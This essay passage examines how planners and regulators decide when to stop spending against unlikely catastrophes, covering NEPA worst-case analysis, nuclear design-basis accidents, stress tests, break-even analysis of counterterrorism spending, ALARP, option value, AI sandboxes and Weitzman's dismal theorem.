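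An agency could exclude the fourth dam scenario only under the last part of the test, the rule of reason. The Council explained that phrase by citing a 1974 court decision that an impact statement need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences". "Remote" describes likelihood, even if "speculative" describes the evidence, and neither the court nor the Council gave a probability below which a consequence counts as remote.

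The Council also declined to define credible evidence narrowly because agencies' projects vary, and cited a dictionary definition of "credible" as "capable of being believed". In 1985 it had called credibility the threshold for applying the rule, but in 1986 it agreed with a commenter that missing information triggered the rule and that credibility was a standard for the evidence used afterwards. Either way, a catastrophe without credible evidence stayed out of the impact statement. Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, argued that the process needed major practical changes and that the amendment alone was unlikely to produce them.

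### The Supreme Court and the Gulf of Mexico

The Ninth Circuit went on requiring worst-case analyses after 1986, reasoning that the old rule had only codified earlier court decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State. The Ninth Circuit had told the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis if it could not make a reasoned assessment of the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer. The justices reversed that ruling. They held that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis, that the 1978 rule had not codified earlier decisions, and that the new rule deserved substantial deference because the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for the change. In a footnote, they repeated the complaint that someone can always add another variable. But they did not call worst-case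 analysis useless or unlawful, and they allowed that the old rule may have been a permissible way to apply the Act.

The decision also shows that the rule could have given an agency little guidance on how much protection to buy. As long as it followed the Act's procedures, the Forest Service could have approved the resort knowing that 15, 50 or even 100 percent of the herd would be lost. The Court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency that described the worst case could still decide that preventing it was not worth the money.

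Twenty-one years later, the blowout of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico showed what can happen when officials set the limit too low. Houck (2010), in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, examined the environmental reviews that came before the explosion, which killed 11 people. The offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had averaged past spills instead of considering the worst one possible, which Houck described as reducing "worst-possible" to "worst-probable". For the western Gulf, it expected spills to total 400 to 21,000 barrels over 40 years, and it assumed that a complete loss of control over a well would last half a day. The Deepwater Horizon well flowed for 87 days and, by the government's estimate, released 4.9 million barrels, more than 200 times the top of that range.

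A long blowout was plausible. A study by the same agency had counted 39 blowouts between 1992 and 2006, and the Ixtoc well in Mexican waters had earlier taken months to bring under control. The 1986 rule covered unlikely catastrophes supported by this sort of evidence, so the agency should have studied a long blowout. Officials seem to have thought a blowout of that size too unlikely to study. The rule did not require them to say how unlikely, so they gave outsiders no figure to compare with the record.

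Neither version of the rule remains in force. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized a February 2025 interim rule that withdrew all of the Council's regulations under the Act. President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order behind them, and the Council concluded that without the order it had no authority to bind other agencies. The Act still applies, and many agencies have now written their own procedures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews under the Act. Courts are therefore less likely to overrule an agency that leaves out a catastrophe as too remote.

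### Design-basis accidents

Nuclear engineers also had to decide which accidents to plan for, and they did so partly by counting failures. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. The classic example is a clean break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Under US rules, designers also assume that the plant loses outside power and that one safety component fails, whichever would do the most harm. Even then, the emergency cooling must keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Designers do not have to assume that a second, independent component fails.

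The rule "one failure but not two" excludes scenarios by how unlikely they are, even though it does not mention probability. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails 1 time in 100. A break together with the failure of one particular pump should happen about once in a million years. A break in which both pumps fail should happen about once in 100 million years, and the designer may ignore it.

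For some hazards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission states its likelihood threshold openly. Its *Standard Review Plan*, a manual for the staff who review plant designs, covers accidents at nearby factories, railways and pipelines. Such an accident belongs in the design basis if it has more than about a 1 in 10 million chance per year of leading to radiation exposures above the official guideline. Critics can dispute this number more easily than the word "credible", because two people can accept the word and mean likelihoods a thousand times apart.

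The arithmetic for the two pumps also assumes that they fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, the operator had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, and one of about 14 meters disabled nearly all of the backup generators at once. The Belgian stress tests that followed set probability aside, but they still limited the worst case by letting operators count on outside equipment within a few days. The regulator could have assumed that the roads would be blocked for a month, but presumably thought that too unlikely.

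Focusing on the most severe credible accident can also draw engineers' attention away from likelier ones. The Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full attempt to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents, found that small pipe breaks and routine disturbances, followed by further failures, contributed more to the total risk than the large pipe break that had dominated design. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later was of the smaller kind. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

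### What makes a recession severe but plausible

Bank supervisors usually base their limit on history. In its 2013 policy on scenario design, the Federal Reserve said unemployment in its severe scenario would normally rise by 3 to 5 percentage points and reach at least 10 percent, in line with severe recessions since the Second World War. Unemployment peaks at 10 percent in the 2026 scenario. The monthly US rate has reached that level in three episodes since 1948 (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), or about once every 26 years.

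A scenario modeled on past recessions implies a rough likelihood, although the Federal Reserve does not present it as a probability and its scenario also includes falls in property prices that did not accompany all three episodes. In the 1930s about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. If the Federal Reserve tested banks against that instead, many would presumably need more capital to pass, even though testing for a depression does not change how severe one would be.

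A supervisor who picks scenarios by hand may choose one so extreme that bankers dismiss it, or one that misses the combination of events that would do a particular bank the most harm. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), Thomas Breuer and colleagues suggested first setting a limit of plausibility, then searching all the scenarios within it for the one that causes the largest loss.

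### The worst probability model within a set distance

That method finds a single worst scenario. In *Systematic Stress Tests with Entropic Plausibility Constraints* (2013), Breuer and the mathematician Imre Csiszár applied the same idea to whole probability models. They start with a reference model P, which is the best available estimate of how likely each outcome is. Because P may be wrong, they consider every alternative model Q within a distance k of it and look for the one with the highest expected loss:

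worst expected loss = the largest expected loss under any Q for which D(Q‖P) ≤ k

The distance D is called relative entropy. If P gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and Q gives it qᵢ, then

D(Q‖P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

This distance is zero when the two models agree, and it grows quickly when outcomes that are rare under P are common under Q. To find the worst model, one multiplies each pᵢ by e^(θ × lossᵢ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising θ moves more probability toward the worst outcomes, and the search ends when the distance reaches k.

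With only one possible catastrophe, the model comes down to a single number. If its reference probability is p, an alternative probability q is admissible when

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ k

With a reference probability of 1 percent and a limit of 0.05, the worst admissible probability is about 5.5 percent. At q = 5.5 percent, the first term is 0.0938 and the second is −0.0440, so their sum is 0.0498, just inside the limit. For a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion, the expected loss rises from $10 billion under the reference model to about $55 billion.

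This is a worst case over likelihoods, not over outcomes, and it avoids the extremes of maximin. The planner neither trusts the 1 percent completely nor acts as if the disaster were certain. Because the result is a likelihood, the planner can put it into the stopping rule. The next table does so for the earlier example, in which every $6.9 billion of protection halves the risk, and uses the worst admissible probability as the likelihood with no spending:

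| Limit k | Worst admissible probability | Best spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | $10bn |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | $17bn |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | $21bn |
| 0.5 | 22% | $31bn |
| 4.6 or more | 100% | $46bn |

The last row is Cheney's one percent doctrine. When the estimate is 1 percent and the distance is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, the admissible models include one in which the disaster is certain.

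With a limit, the search for the worst case ends in one answer, which the planner with the dam could not get by imagining further failures. But the disaster and the reference estimate are the same in every row of the table, so the budget goes from nothing to $46 billion only because the planner has chosen a different k.

Evidence can narrow that choice. Suppose the probabilities are yearly. If the true chance were 5.5 percent, 20 years would still pass without the disaster about 32 percent of the time, so a clean record of that length would not justify excluding that figure. Sixty years would pass without it only about 3 percent of the time, so a planner with that record could defend a smaller limit. For a new technology with no record, k reflects little more than how much the planner distrusts the first estimate.

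The result also depends on the reference model. If that model assigns the disaster a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the worst admissible probability at a limit of 0.05 falls from 5.5 to about 2.3 percent. If it assigns the disaster zero probability, any model that includes the disaster is infinitely distant, and no finite limit admits it. A regulator whose reference model assumes that every runaway well is brought under control within half a day would never find an 87-day blowout by this method.

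Still, a planner who states p and k gives critics two numbers to dispute, while one who relies on the word "credible" makes the same kind of choice without showing it. Under maximin, that choice can have an enormous effect on spending. In the earlier example, a maximin planner would pay $900 billion to remove any real chance of a $1,000 billion loss. If "credible" in practice means a likelihood of at least one in a million, the planner spends $900 billion on a threat with a likelihood of 1.1 in a million and nothing on an equally severe one at 0.9 in a million, although their expected losses differ by only $200,000.

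## Stopping rules for cases where likelihoods are poorly known

Even when planners can't defend a reference probability or a limit on its error, they can often judge whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than some threshold, and that is enough for many decisions.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts with the precaution and works backward to the threshold. Suppose a precaution costs C a year and removes a share r of the yearly risk of a loss L. If the catastrophe has a yearly likelihood of p, the precaution saves p × L × r in expected loss. It is worth buying when that saving is at least C, so the break-even probability is

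p* = C ÷ (L × r)

A program that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk of a $1,000 billion loss has a break-even probability of 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 2 percent a year. A planner who is confident that the loss is more likely than that should buy the program, and doesn't need to work out whether the likelihood is 3 percent or 30. If the program removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 10 percent. Jones's condition for spending nothing applies the same calculation to the first dollar.

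Break-even analysis works as a stopping rule only if the planner applies it to each addition separately, because testing a program as a whole can hide waste. Suppose the first $4 billion of a $10 billion program removes 40 percent of the risk and the other $6 billion removes another 10 percent. The first part breaks even at a likelihood of 1 percent, the second at 6 percent, and the whole program at 2 percent. If the true likelihood is 3 percent, the whole program passes the test, but the planner should buy only the first part.

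Officials can also stop too early. In *Breaking Bad?*, the law professor Farber (2014) describes US standards for preventing prison rape that passed a break-even test so easily that commentators asked for stricter ones. The Department of Justice declined. Farber thinks the test made it easier to decline because it compared the proposed standards only with having none.

### US homeland security after 2001

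*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) applies break-even analysis to the money the United States added to domestic counterterrorism after September 11, 2001. It puts the increase at $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars, made up of $50 billion from federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. It leaves out about $10 billion in private spending and nearly $50 billion in other costs, such as the time passengers lose in airport security lines.

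They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50 percent. This is generous to the new spending, because governments tend to adopt the most cost-effective measures first. The last column shows how many attacks a year would have to succeed, if there were no counterterrorism measures at all, for the $75 billion to break even:

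| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

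In the twelve years after September 11, Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States. Those terrorists killed 19 people. Even if all 54 cases had done as much damage as the Boston bombing, that would be fewer than five such attacks a year, while the spending would have to prevent 300 a year to be justified.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, had earlier estimated 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. They assumed that the new spending removed 45 percent of the risk and that a successful car bomb in Times Square would have cost $100 million. In 2014 they valued the same bomb at $500 million, which accounts for most of the difference. They also wrote in 2011 that the spending would have to stop all 1,667 attacks, but their own formula requires it to stop only 45 percent of them, or 750.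 Neither change justifies the spending, since preventing 150 Boston-sized attacks a year is also far beyond anything in the record.

Cheaper programs are easier to justify by the same method. If the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget removes 90 percent of the risk, it breaks even by preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people might find this plausible.

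By the 2011 figures, the extra spending would break even at a 3.3 percent annual chance of a nuclear explosion in a crowded American city. A 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda merely had a bomb, the kind of risk Cheney's one percent doctrine addresses, would not be enough to justify it. Mueller and Stewart add that anyone who thinks such an explosion is likely should want the money spent on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on guarding buildings.

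### Deterrence, fear and political damage

A defender of the spending could say that there were few attacks because security deterred them. The objection is fair, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without security, and the break-even figure counts those attacks. Mueller and Stewart answer that determined terrorists who find one target guarded can easily choose another. They also point out that few plots came to light in the months and years after September 11, before most of the new measures were working. That is better evidence than the low numbers of later years, though the war in Afghanistan may also have disrupted al-Qaeda's plans. For the spending to break even, deterrence would have to have prevented hundreds of attacks a year.

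Mueller and Stewart doubt that the authorities foiled many plots in secret, because police agencies usually publicize their successes. The Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked officials for examples of foiled plots, even described in general terms, and received none.

Another objection is that terrorism causes more fear than other dangers and so deserves more spending. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. But even if planners doubled every loss in the table, the spending would still have to prevent 150 Boston-sized attacks a year to break even. Mueller and Stewart add that the Fort Hood shooting, which killed 13 people, does not seem to have caused widespread fear. They also argue that officials who give in to fear may spend money that could save more lives elsewhere.

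Politicians have their own reasons to overspend on security. The journalist James Fallows observed that nobody can prove a politician wrong for supporting extra security, while one who cuts it will get the blame for any later attack. In their 2011 paper, Mueller and Stewart reply that this may explain the spending but doesn't justify it, and that voters often accept restraint. Ronald Reagan, for example, withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and won re-election in 1984. But none of their examples of restraint followed an attack on the scale of September 11.

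Their conclusion is weakest for attacks that might set off a long war. They estimate that the extra spending would break even if, without it, an attack would provoke a war as expensive as the one in Iraq about once every 30 years. That frequency does not seem absurd after 2001. They reply that a government worried about overreacting should find ways to restrain itself, and that the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

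### When a range settles the matter

The counterterrorism case is fairly easy because the break-even figures for ordinary attacks are so far from the historical record. In closer cases, a planner can compare the break-even probability with a range. Sunstein suggests that regulators might put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2 and 30 percent in one case and between 1 and 5 percent in another. If these were yearly likelihoods, the $10 billion program, which breaks even at 2 percent, would at least break even anywhere in the wider range. In the narrower one, it could lose $5 billion a year or gain $15 billion, depending on the true figure. Even a wide range can settle the decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even probability.

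In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The rule should go ahead even if analysts can say nothing about where in that range the benefits will fall, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. For the same reason, in another of his examples, regulators should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits. These ranges are enough to decide whether to act, but a stricter cybersecurity rule might be better still.

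Break-even analysis can't help when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap too much. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs and benefits might each be anything from zero to $900 billion. In another of his examples, the benefits are $900 million, but nobody can give probabilities for a wide range of exceptionally serious harms.

Farber doubts that officials who can't estimate a probability can reliably say how high or low it might be. He lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Fukushima accident. When nothing goes wrong for years, officials may also come to treat a small risk as zero.

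He warns in particular against asking only whether the likelihood of harm is probably above the break-even point. Suppose a planner is 90 percent confident that the likelihood of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The likelihood is probably below the break-even point of 2 percent, but its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 percent, so the planner should buy the program.

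Farber suggests surveying a broad group of outside experts to reduce groupthink. Insurance prices might also help in estimating likelihoods. According to Mueller and Stewart's 2011 paper, the median terrorism premium for a $303 million property in 2009 was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of total loss below 1 in 30,000. But the US government had agreed to share large terrorism losses with insurers, so the premium may understate the risk.

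### Minimax regret

Some rules use no likelihoods but still account for the cost of a precaution. One is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario. The planner picks the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

Take the planner who can pay $900 billion to remove the danger of a $1,000 billion disaster. The figures are in billions of dollars, with regrets in brackets:

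| Option | No threat arises | A threat arises | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | −1,000 (100) | 100 |
| Remove the danger | −900 (900) | −900 (0) | 900 |

Maximin requires removal here, but minimax regret recommends doing nothing. Removal wastes $900 billion if no threat arises, while doing nothing costs only $100 billion more than removal if one does.

The rule switches to removal when the price falls below $500 billion, so the planner would pay $499 billion to remove even a one-in-a-million danger. With only two options and two scenarios, the rule amounts to assuming a 50 percent chance of a threat, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary.

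Minimax regret at least accounts for the value of partial protection. Suppose the planner can also buy the $20 billion safeguard that stops most threats but not all. If a threat gets past it, the planner's regret at not having removed the danger for $900 billion is $120 billion. The largest regret from doing nothing is $980 billion, because the safeguard might have stopped the threat, and the largest regret from removal is $900 billion. The rule therefore selects the safeguard, which maximin never does.

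Its main weakness is that a new option can change how it ranks the old ones. Suppose the danger is a dam, and removing it costs $450 billion. A developer then offers to build a city below the dam, which would bring $200 billion if the dam holds and raise the total loss to $1,500 billion if it fails:

| Option | Dam holds | Dam fails | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after the offer |
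|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | 550 | 550 |
| Remove the dam | −450 | −450 | 450 | 650 |
| Build the city | +200 | −1,500 | – | 1,050 |

The planner would remove the dam if there were no offer. Once the developer makes one, the planner turns it down but leaves the dam standing, although nothing about the dam has changed. The planner rejects the opportunity that removal would arguably give up, so losing it is a strange reason to stop protecting the people who already live below the dam. The rule breaks one of Milnor's basic requirements, that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others.

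### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law favors protection but lets employers stop spending at some point. They must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's definition. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can stop after showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

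An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the owner stop as soon as the next measure cost more than it saved. Under ALARP the owner has to go further. If g is how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate, the break-even probability becomes

p* = C ÷ (g × L × r)

A g of 3 would require the $10 billion program at any likelihood above about 0.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and a g of 10 would lower the threshold to 0.2 percent. The owner has the burden of proof but, unlike Schneier's worst-case thinker, doesn't have to prove that disaster is impossible.

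HSE also divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators usually don't ask for further precautions. A risk between these limits is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, the division comes from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) later extended it to other hazards.

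A hazard can meet these limits on individual risk and still be catastrophic. If it has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 70 million people in a country, each person's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but the expected loss is 70 deaths a year. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* therefore tells inspectors to consider societal risk as well. It also says that if a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk should count against the measure's benefits.

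The largest gap in the test is that HSE requires gross disproportion but does not define it. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, notes the missing definition and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. That is useful for a pipeline, since engineers have built many of them, but much less useful for a new technology.

*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that the three regions are meant to apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. But a regulator who calls such a risk tolerable instead of unacceptable is still making a rough judgment about its likelihood.

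### Paying to keep a choice open

When people can't judge a likelihood now but may learn more about it later, they can sometimes put off the decision. Waiting is especially valuable if one of the choices is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone deciding whether to develop wilderness should count losing the chance to decide later as a cost of developing it now. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

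Suppose a city can earn $100 million by building on a marsh. The marsh may turn out to be useless, or it may provide flood protection worth $250 million, which building would destroy for good. A one-year study that delays construction would cost $10 million in all and would show which is true. If there is a 30 percent chance that the marsh is valuable, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Choice | Marsh is useless | Marsh is valuable | Expected result |
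|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −150 | +25 |
| Study first, then decide | +90 | −10 | +60 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now has a positive expected result, but studying first is better because it lets the city avoid the $150 million loss. The city should be willing to pay up to $45 million for the study. It doesn't need to know the likelihood precisely, since studying first is best whenever the chance that the marsh is valuable is between about 7 and 90 percent.

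That result depends on the study giving an answer. If it had only a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, the expected result of studying first would fall to $19.5 million, and the city should build now. So applying the rule requires estimating how much people will learn, which may be as hard as estimating the danger. Sunstein similarly argues that regulators should in principle compare the costs and benefits of delay, but that the lack of information that makes them want to wait will usually prevent them from doing so. In a pandemic, a delay can lead to many deaths.

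Christian Gollier and colleagues studied pollutants that build up over time and found that greater scientific uncertainty calls for stricter limits today only under certain conditions (described in Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*). One condition is that people's prudence (how much more they save when the future becomes riskier) is at least twice their aversion to risk.

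Precautions can be irreversible too. A city that removes a dam to prevent a flood can't easily rebuild it if engineers later find that it was sound. In such cases, option value is a reason to delay the precaution.

### The wait-and-monitor zone

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, has worked out when a regulator should wait before deciding about a new technology such as an AI system. The regulator can mistakenly block a harmless technology or allow a harmful one. Scientific tests give the technology a score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher, but some harmless ones score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator chooses a cutoff and blocks anything that scores above it.

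The best cutoff depends on a ratio, here called R:

R = (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

Each cost is the extra cost of making the mistake instead of the right decision. The cutoff also depends on d′, the distance between the average scores of harmless and harmful technologies, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of score follow bell curves of the same width, and harmless technologies score zero on average, then

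best cutoff = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

When R is very small, the cutoff is so low that almost any test result would lead the regulator to block the technology. Waiting for the result is then pointless, so the regulator should block it now. When R is very large, almost any result would lead the regulator to allow the technology, so the regulator should allow it now. For values of R in between, the evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends a policy of "wait-and-monitor".

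The next table uses a simplified version of the model. The regulator blocks immediately if even a harmless technology would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing the test, and allows immediately if even a harmful one would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing it:

| How well tests separate harmful from harmless (d′) | Block now if R is below | Allow now if R is above |
|---|---|---|
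| 0.2 (poorly) | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 1 (moderately) | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 (well) | 0.0013 | 775 |

Better tests widen the zone in which waiting makes sense. If the tests are worthless, the zone disappears, and the regulator should block the technology when R is below 1 and allow it when R is above 1. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarization. People who don't trust the science act as if the tests were worthless, so those who fear the technology want to stop it at once and those who hope for its benefits want no restrictions.

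The zone depends on both how bad each mistake would be and the chance that the technology is harmful, because R includes both. Suppose wrongly allowing the technology would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, and d′ is 1. If there is a 50 percent chance that it is harmful, R is 0.001 and the regulator should block it now. At 1 percent, R is about 0.1 and the regulator should wait. At 1 in 100,000, R is about 100 and the regulator should allow it. The regulator therefore needs at least a rough likelihood. Someone who considered the harm infinitely bad would set R to zero and block the technology at any likelihood, so Kaivanto requires the losses to be finite.

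The costs also have to be those of a particular measure, since a total ban and a limit on use would do different amounts of damage if the technology proved harmless. If several measures are strong candidates for immediate action, Kaivanto would choose the one with the highest net benefit, so a regulator still needs ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how strict to be.

A regulator can also change R by running a small trial. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale, usually under close supervision. This reduces the harm a dangerous product could do, so a product that might otherwise be banned immediately can move into the wait-and-monitor zone. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Kaivanto thinks they can work for specific applications of general-purpose AI models, but not for the models themselves.

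## When likelihoods do not give a stopping point either

Kaivanto's wait-and-monitor rule requires finite losses, as does any rule that multiplies a loss by its likelihood. The best reply for defenders of worst-case reasoning is therefore that, if the worst outcomes are bad enough, even a planner who knows every likelihood may find no point at which to stop spending.

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 10 chance of costing $10 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of costing $100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1,000 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each loss were only five times the one before, with the same likelihoods, the possibilities would add $1 billion, then $0.5 billion, then $0.25 billion, and so on, and the total would never pass $2 billion.

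### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change could lead to a sum that does not converge, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

He starts with how much people can learn from evidence. Suppose the losses from warming follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. Researchers can estimate the width from past observations, but they can't rule out a much wider curve. When they average over all the possible widths, they get a curve with a fat tail, meaning the likelihood of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number gets rid of it.

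The other half of Weitzman's argument is the assumption, shared with Martin and Pindyck, that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In a common version of the formula, people value an extra dollar four times as much when their consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1 percent of its original level. As consumption approaches zero, their utility (satisfaction) falls without limit, and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit.

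Weitzman then multiplies the value of the extra dollar in each outcome by the likelihood of that outcome. Far out in the tail, the value rises faster than the likelihood falls, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people today should give up almost everything they have to secure one more dollar for that future.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives a version simple enough to calculate. He makes the deliberately harsh assumption that warming of T degrees Celsius leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of the consumption they would otherwise have, so 9 degrees leaves them a tenth. An extra dollar is then worth (1 + T)² times as much as it would be without warming. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 degrees. The chance of at least 20 degrees is 0.0045 percent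 under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 percent under the fat-tailed one.

This table shows the average value of the extra dollar when a planner counts only warming up to some limit:

| Warming counted | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 degrees | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Up to 20 degrees | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Up to 100 degrees | 13.0 | 41 |
| Up to 1,000 degrees | 13.0 | 198 |

The planner can ignore warming beyond 20 degrees if the tail is thin, but a fat tail keeps adding to the total even at 100 degrees, which nobody expects.

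For the real climate, Weitzman estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10 degrees of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20. He based these figures loosely on 22 published studies and added an allowance for carbon escaping from thawing soils. He called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but thought the uncertainty strengthened his case, because the tail is fatter the less people know about it.

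The theorem partly supports worst-case reasoning, because it shows that the rarest outcomes can matter more than all the others combined. But it doesn't support leaving out likelihoods, because whether the sum converges depends on how quickly they fall.

### How special the conditions are

The economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticizing, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. The tail has to be very fat, or people have to be very averse to risk.

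Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the difference with building codes for earthquakes. Suppose officials plan for earthquakes that come at least once a century and decide to keep buildings 100 meters from a fault. As they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the distance they require usually soon stops changing much. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and no distance would be best.

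In Pindyck's simplified model, the average value of an extra dollar is infinite when risk aversion is at least as high as a number that measures how fast the likelihood falls in the tail. A lower tail number means a fatter tail. In his example, risk aversion is 2 and the tail number is 4/3, so the average is infinite.

Nordhaus estimated the tail number from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for all falls above 15 percent and about 2.4 for those above 70 percent. Taking 3 as a rough figure, he concluded that the theorem would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. His threshold seems to be one too high, because his formula uses the slope of the density curve, which is one lower than the slope he estimated. A threshold of 3, or of 2.4 for the worst disasters, is less reassuring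 because it falls inside the usual range for risk aversion, which Pindyck puts at 1.5 to 4. At the common value of 2, though, the sum is still finite.

The larger difficulty is that these countries could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. In a global disaster there would be nobody outside to help, so past national disasters may be weak evidence about the most extreme cases.

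Nordhaus also objects to the utility formula. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, society should pay even if the chance of a hit is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. He adds that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their damage would be the same whatever people chose, so it shouldn't affect how much people spend.

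The marginal stopping rule depends on how much risk the next dollar removes. An infinite loss gives no reason to buy a precaution that can't prevent it, but if the precaution might reduce the risk even slightly, its expected benefit is infinite.

### What happens when the loss has a limit

The obvious remedy is to deny that any loss is infinite. Weitzman does this himself by setting a lowest level of consumption, below which civilization ends. He derives this level from how much people would pay to reduce the chance of that happening. He puts the value of one person's life at about 100 times yearly consumption. He presumes the figure for civilization is much higher, but he doesn't know how much.

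With risk aversion of 2, his formulas reduce to a simple one. If the catastrophe has likelihood p, and avoiding the death of civilization is worth V times consumption per person, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is

share = pV ÷ (1 + pV)

| Value of civilization (V) | Likelihood of 0.5% | Likelihood of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

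The 83 percent in the first column of results is Weitzman's own example. The result is no longer infinite, but a planner who knows that the likelihood is exactly 0.5 percent could still defend spending a third of consumption or nearly all of it. A tenfold error in V matters as much as a tenfold error in the likelihood.

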